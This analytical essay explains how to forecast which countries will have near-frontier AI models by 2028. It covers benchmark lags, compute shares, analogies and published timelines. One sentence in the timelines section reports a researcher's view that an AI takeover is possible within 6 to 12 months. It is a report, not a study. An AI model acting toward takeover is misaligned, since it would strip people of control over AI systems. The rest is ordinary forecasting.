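Probably only one of the fifteen past bets was decisive, so a forecaster should start by doubting that any single AI decision will fix a country's position for decades. Forecasting where countries will stand in a few years is harder, and many published forecasts are too vague to check. In July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen 2026) reported analysts' view that a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". That could mean the gap would shrink soon, or that it would shrink to a few weeks. Either way, a reader could not check the forecast without knowing how to measure the gap.

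### Questions with checkable answers

A more useful question is which countries will have a domestically built model within twelve months of the frontier in December 2028. Forecasters need to define each part of that question before assigning it a probability.

To measure the frontier, a forecaster can use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

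Converting scores into months of lag is hard. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that companies release models at irregular intervals, so a trailing model usually scores between two earlier frontier models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 (136.6) and o1 of December 2024 (142.7). R1 was about one month behind if we count from o1 and four months behind if we count from o1-mini. Interpolating linearly between the two gives three months.

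The same problem affects averages. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by eight points. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap is about seven months rather than four.

A forecaster can avoid counting months by asking whether the best public model from a company based in the country will score at least as high on 31 December 2028 as the best public model anywhere had scored by 31 December 2027. "Home-built" should then mean that the company trained the model from scratch, which was roughly the issue when South Korea dropped Naver from its contest. The question also needs a rule for nationality, because one of Epoch AI's tables lists Google DeepMind's models as American and British, and a later one lists them as American only. Under the first labelling, Britain already has a frontier model.

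Other questions about national positions can have equally definite answers:

- Will the highest-scoring public model on the index on 31 December 2028 come from an American company? American companies have led at each of the last four year-ends, so Laplace's formula gives 5/6, or 83 percent.
- Will China have more than 10 percent of the world's installed AI compute on that date, by Epoch AI's estimate?
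- Will Rapidus have sold 2-nanometre chips in volume to a customer that isn't one of its shareholders?
- Will more than 40 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees use AI in Eurostat's 2028 survey, twice the 2025 share? This one suits anyone who accepts Ding's theory that widespread use matters most.

### A worked forecast for China

China is the best example because it has the longest record. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. If lags vary proportionally around seven months and exceed 14 months about one time in 20, they would exceed 12 months about one time in ten, so China would pass the test about 90 percent of the time.

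Counting by year-end gives a lower estimate. China passed in December 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145, above o1, the best model of a year earlier. It would also have passed at the end of 2024 and almost certainly will at the end of 2026. For three passes out of three, Laplace's formula gives 4/5, or 80 percent. A starting point of 85 percent is about midway between the two estimates.

The adjustments are easier to apply to odds, which are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A probability of 85 percent is odds of about 5.7 to 1. Evidence that makes a yes less likely multiplies the odds by a number below one:

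| Step | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 85% |
| Compute already in China | 0.7 | 80% |
| Talent | 1.3 | 84% |
| Access to new chips | 0.7 | 78% |
| AI speeding up American research | 0.75 | 73% |

These multipliers are judgements. China has only about a tenth of the world's installed AI compute, which would justify a harsher multiplier if the base rate didn't already cover four years of American chip controls. Chinese developers kept their average lag to seven months through most of the resulting chip shortage.

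Talent is one of China's strengths. Caixin Global (2026) reports that, in Stanford's AI Index, China produced 41 percent of top papers and 30 notable models, compared with America's 50 models. But China's access to new chips worsened in late 2026, when Washington restricted renting compute abroad and Nvidia stopped shipping to China.

The last adjustment comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on its own index until October 2025 and about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI itself.

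Suppose the American frontier keeps moving at 29 points a year, and China is eight points behind at the end of 2026. China passes if its best model is within 29 points of the top in December 2028. If Chinese models gain only 15 points a year, the gap reaches 36 and China fails. If they gain at least 18.5 a year, only about a quarter more than the old rate, it passes. This treats METR's index and Epoch AI's as equivalent. Both put the old pace at about 14 or 15 points a year, but they use different tests. Chinese developers would therefore need only a modest share of the speed-up, which is why the multiplier is 0.75 rather than much lower.

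Pessimistic multipliers of 0.5, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.5 would give 44 percent, and optimistic ones of 0.9, 1.5, 0.9 and 1 would give 87 percent. The forecast is 73 percent, with a range of roughly 45 to 87 percent. The 73 percent is probably a little too low because the compute and chip-access steps overlap, since a country short of new chips soon becomes short of compute.

A forecaster can score the result in 2029 by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 73 percent scores 0.07 if China passes and 0.53 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

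Similar reasoning, done less carefully, gives about 98 percent for the United States, 30 percent for France and 20 percent for South Korea. France would have passed in May 2025 on the central estimate. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 that month, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scored 130, though the uncertainty around that score runs from 125 to 136. The hard part for Mistral is paying for another three years at the frontier's new pace. Most other countries belong below 10 percent.

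### Four analogies and where they fail

*Soviet cloning and learning from American models.* Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, partly through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models. The split matters because a copier's lag depends on what the leader does next. They think the useful question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

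Suppose Chinese models gain 14 points a year, start eight points behind, and American companies stop improving theirs. If all the Chinese progress is home-grown, China catches up in about seven months. If half of it comes from American work and that half stops at once, catching up takes about 14 months. The actual time would probably be in between, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for a while.

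The analogy between Soviet copying of IBM's machines and Chinese distillation of AI models fails on speed and dependence. Copying the machines took Soviet engineers years, while distillation needs little more than answers from a model already on sale. Chinese developers also sometimes lead, which they couldn't do by copying alone. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. The Soviet comparison works better for chips, where Huawei remains years behind and short of good memory.

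*The Fifth Generation and betting on one AI method.* ICOT designed its hardware for logic programming, and AI research then moved to other methods. Countries that buy hundreds of thousands of chips for today's neural networks could be surprised in the same way, but nearly all of them have chosen the same method. If it stalls, they will all have wasted money, and their positions relative to one another may not change much. Neural networks also have paying customers, which ICOT's programs never did. The analogy would fit a country that built its national programme around a special chip or an unusual kind of model.

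Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that Japan's 1981 announcement set off a global AI arms race that lasted over a decade and has policy lessons for the present race between the United States and China. Both races involve the United States and a rising Asian economy. For a forecaster, the 1980s episode suggests that a rival's announcement predicts other governments' spending better than it predicts the rival's success. The parallel is weaker on the threat itself, because Japan had announced a research plan when other governments reacted, whereas Chinese companies already have models that American firms choose to use.

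The AI positions of most countries outside the United States and China resemble that of Europe's chip industry, which gradually lost scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, which were traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers. None of them left through a single decision. As in Europe's chip industry, each round of investment that a country skips makes the next one more expensive.

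But according to the same paper, a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because companies can rent computing from abroad. A French developer can train on rented American chips even if France owns no data centre, though this depends on the US government's permission. Europe's chipmakers could fall back on making older chips for cars, but old AI models have no similar market when a better one is free to download.

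*Huawei and a supplier that a government may later bar.* Buyers' governments refused Huawei's base stations, whereas with AI chips the seller's government blocks the sale. In late November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the new American rules, according to a report by The Verge that appears in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Countries that refused Huawei could buy from Ericsson or Nokia at modest extra cost, but nobody sells a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips in large numbers to everyone who wants them. So the 5G experience makes dependence on chips look safer than it is. It makes dependence on open-weight models look riskier than it is, because a company can keep running a banned supplier's model or replace it in months.

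### Why one purchase of compute doesn't last

A country that buys a lot of chips once will soon have a small share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Call this year's sales 1. Last year's were then 1/2.5 = 0.4, the year before's 0.16, and so on, so all the chips ever sold add up to

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

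A country that buys 5 percent of this year's chips, and owned none before, has 3.0 percent of the total stock, which is 1.67 times this year's purchases. If it buys no more, its share falls to 1.2 percent next year, when the stock is 2.5 times as large, and to 0.5 percent the year after.

The calculation assumes that sales have always grown at the same rate, that they continue to do so, and that nobody retires old chips. Sales actually grew about sixfold in 2023, which makes little difference because the early years contribute so few chips. Epoch AI sees signs of a slowdown but can't tell whether they are real, since Nvidia hadn't yet recorded sales of its next generation of chips. The growth rate matters less than one might think:

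| Yearly growth in compute sold | Share in the year of purchase | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2.5-fold | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 3-fold | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

If buyers retired old chips, the country's share would fall a little more slowly at first, then drop to zero when its own chips wore out. To keep its 3 percent share, the country would need to buy 3 percent of each later year's sales. In the first year it would have to buy 1.5 times as much compute as in its original purchase, and in each year after that, 2.5 times as much as the year before. Its spending would rise more slowly, because compute keeps getting cheaper.

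A single large site loses its rank even faster. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a data centre that matches the largest when it opens has about a tenth of the leader's capacity two years later.

### Will AI lock countries in more firmly than chips or phones did?

The main reason to expect stronger lock-in is that AI now helps to build better AI, so the leader's product speeds up the leader's own research. Factory learning curves also gave leaders increasing returns, but some of the learning leaked to rivals. An AI company can keep its best model to itself and use it only for research. None of the fifteen past cases has anything quite like this, so a forecaster can't use their base rate to settle how much it matters.

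Cost adds to the effect. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, private AI investment in the United States is $285.9 billion, several times what the EU's Chips Act is meant to raise over most of a decade. The third reason is that the American government can stop chip shipments to whole countries within weeks, a power no government had over railways or keyboards. These controls don't stop every shipment, though. AI Forecast Ledger quotes reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington never approved for China, turned up in Chinese data centres with links to Megaspeed.

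A country that does nothing can still download very good models. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI measured in October 2025, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. By contrast, a country that missed out on a phone standard or a chip generation usually waited years for an equivalent. The free supply depends on companies continuing to publish their models, and the most capable companies that do so are mostly Chinese.

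Software that can move between machines also weakens lock-in. Singapore's developers switched from American models to a Chinese one, and DoorDash thought it could replace a model in six months. Moving a finished model to different chips is much easier than training a new one on them, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on Huawei's Ascend.

Chips also go out of date quickly. By January 2026 Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A country with the wrong chips can therefore start again in a few years without losing much of value. But this hurts a country that loses its supplier, because its data centres lose most of their relative value before it can find another.

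Lock-in looks weak for countries that only want to use AI, as long as good open-weight models keep appearing. It looks strong in chip production, where Taiwan's position is hard for competitors to challenge. For frontier model development, it depends mostly on whether the research speed-up stays inside a few American companies.

A forecaster can include this in the base rate by averaging two scenarios, weighted by their probability. For example, they might give a 30 percent chance that the speed-up stays with the leaders, and expect 40 percent of large national AI choices to be decisive if it does and 8 percent, a little less than in the past, if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 8, or about 18 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they show how a forecaster can take the speed-up seriously and still expect most national choices not to be decisive.

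There are two good reasons to think the speed-up will spread. First, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if American companies soon train an AI that outperforms human researchers, China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. Second, Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI themselves. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". However, these statements don't show that either company has the compute to do it.

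### Published forecasts of who will lead

Estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China changed direction several times in 2026. The AI Index put the gap between the best models at 2.7 percent in April. ChinaTechNews reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 percent for May and a record low of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In September a researcher told the Associated Press that the American lead was "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips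 and an American crackdown on distillation.

A percentage gap on a benchmark and a nine-month lag can be consistent, because the percentage gap has no fixed meaning in months and shrinks automatically as both countries' models approach a perfect score. A nine-month lag would also be ordinary, since Epoch AI's range since 2023 is four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that found Chinese open-weight models four months behind and much cheaper to use.

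Results for a single model can support both the view that Chinese AI is catching up and the view that it still lags. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the Chinese model took 93 days to match an American closed model. On another index, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points.

### Published forecasts of when

The most detailed recent forecast of timing comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI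 would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They had used several methods:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of the speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing and judging experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each index point speeds up software work | July or December 2027 |
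| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Much of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks. METR's public report also omits the specific evidence for its view that faster growth in training compute can't explain the speed-up.

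The group's record is mixed but unusually easy to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed their dates. Less than three months later, they concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

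Other people have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics.

Timing matters for national positions because many national projects are slow. Japan's FugakuNEXT is due around 2030, and the EU's proposed leading-edge factory would start pilot production between 2030 and 2033. If the AI Futures Project is right, neither can affect who builds the first superhuman AI researcher. If the sceptics are right and progress takes another decade or two, both would matter much more. A forecaster who can't choose between these timelines should make a separate forecast for each and weigh them.

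### What should change a forecast

Some observations would be worth a large revision:

- **The gap in points grows.** If the best Chinese model falls more than a year's worth of frontier progress behind and stays there for six months, the 73 percent should drop below half.
- **A crackdown on distillation works.** If the gap then widens quickly, much of China's progress was American in origin. If nothing happens, China is less of a copier than the Soviet analogy suggests.
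- **Another company shows METR's speed-up.** So far the estimate covers only Anthropic. The same finding at a Chinese company would make lock-in much less likely.
- **Companies stop sharing.** If Chinese developers stop publishing weights, or American ones keep their best models private for a year, countries without their own developers will fall behind.
- **A country keeps buying chips.** Three years of purchases at 3 percent or more of world sales would mean far more than one very large order.
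- **Rapidus or another new factory wins big outside customers.** That would suggest that countries can still enter leading-edge chipmaking.

The size of a revision depends on how much more likely the event is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Suppose a leading Chinese developer finishes training a top model entirely on Ascend chips. A forecaster might have given this a 60 percent chance if China passes the December 2028 test and a 30 percent chance if it fails. The odds that China passes then double, from 2.7 to 5.4, and the forecast rises from 73 to 84 percent.

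Forecasters should revise their estimates much less in response to announcements, because governments make them whether or not a project is going to work. Intel's plans for Magdeburg, the EU's 20 percent target and ICOT's plan for intelligent computers would all have misled a forecaster who counted them as results.
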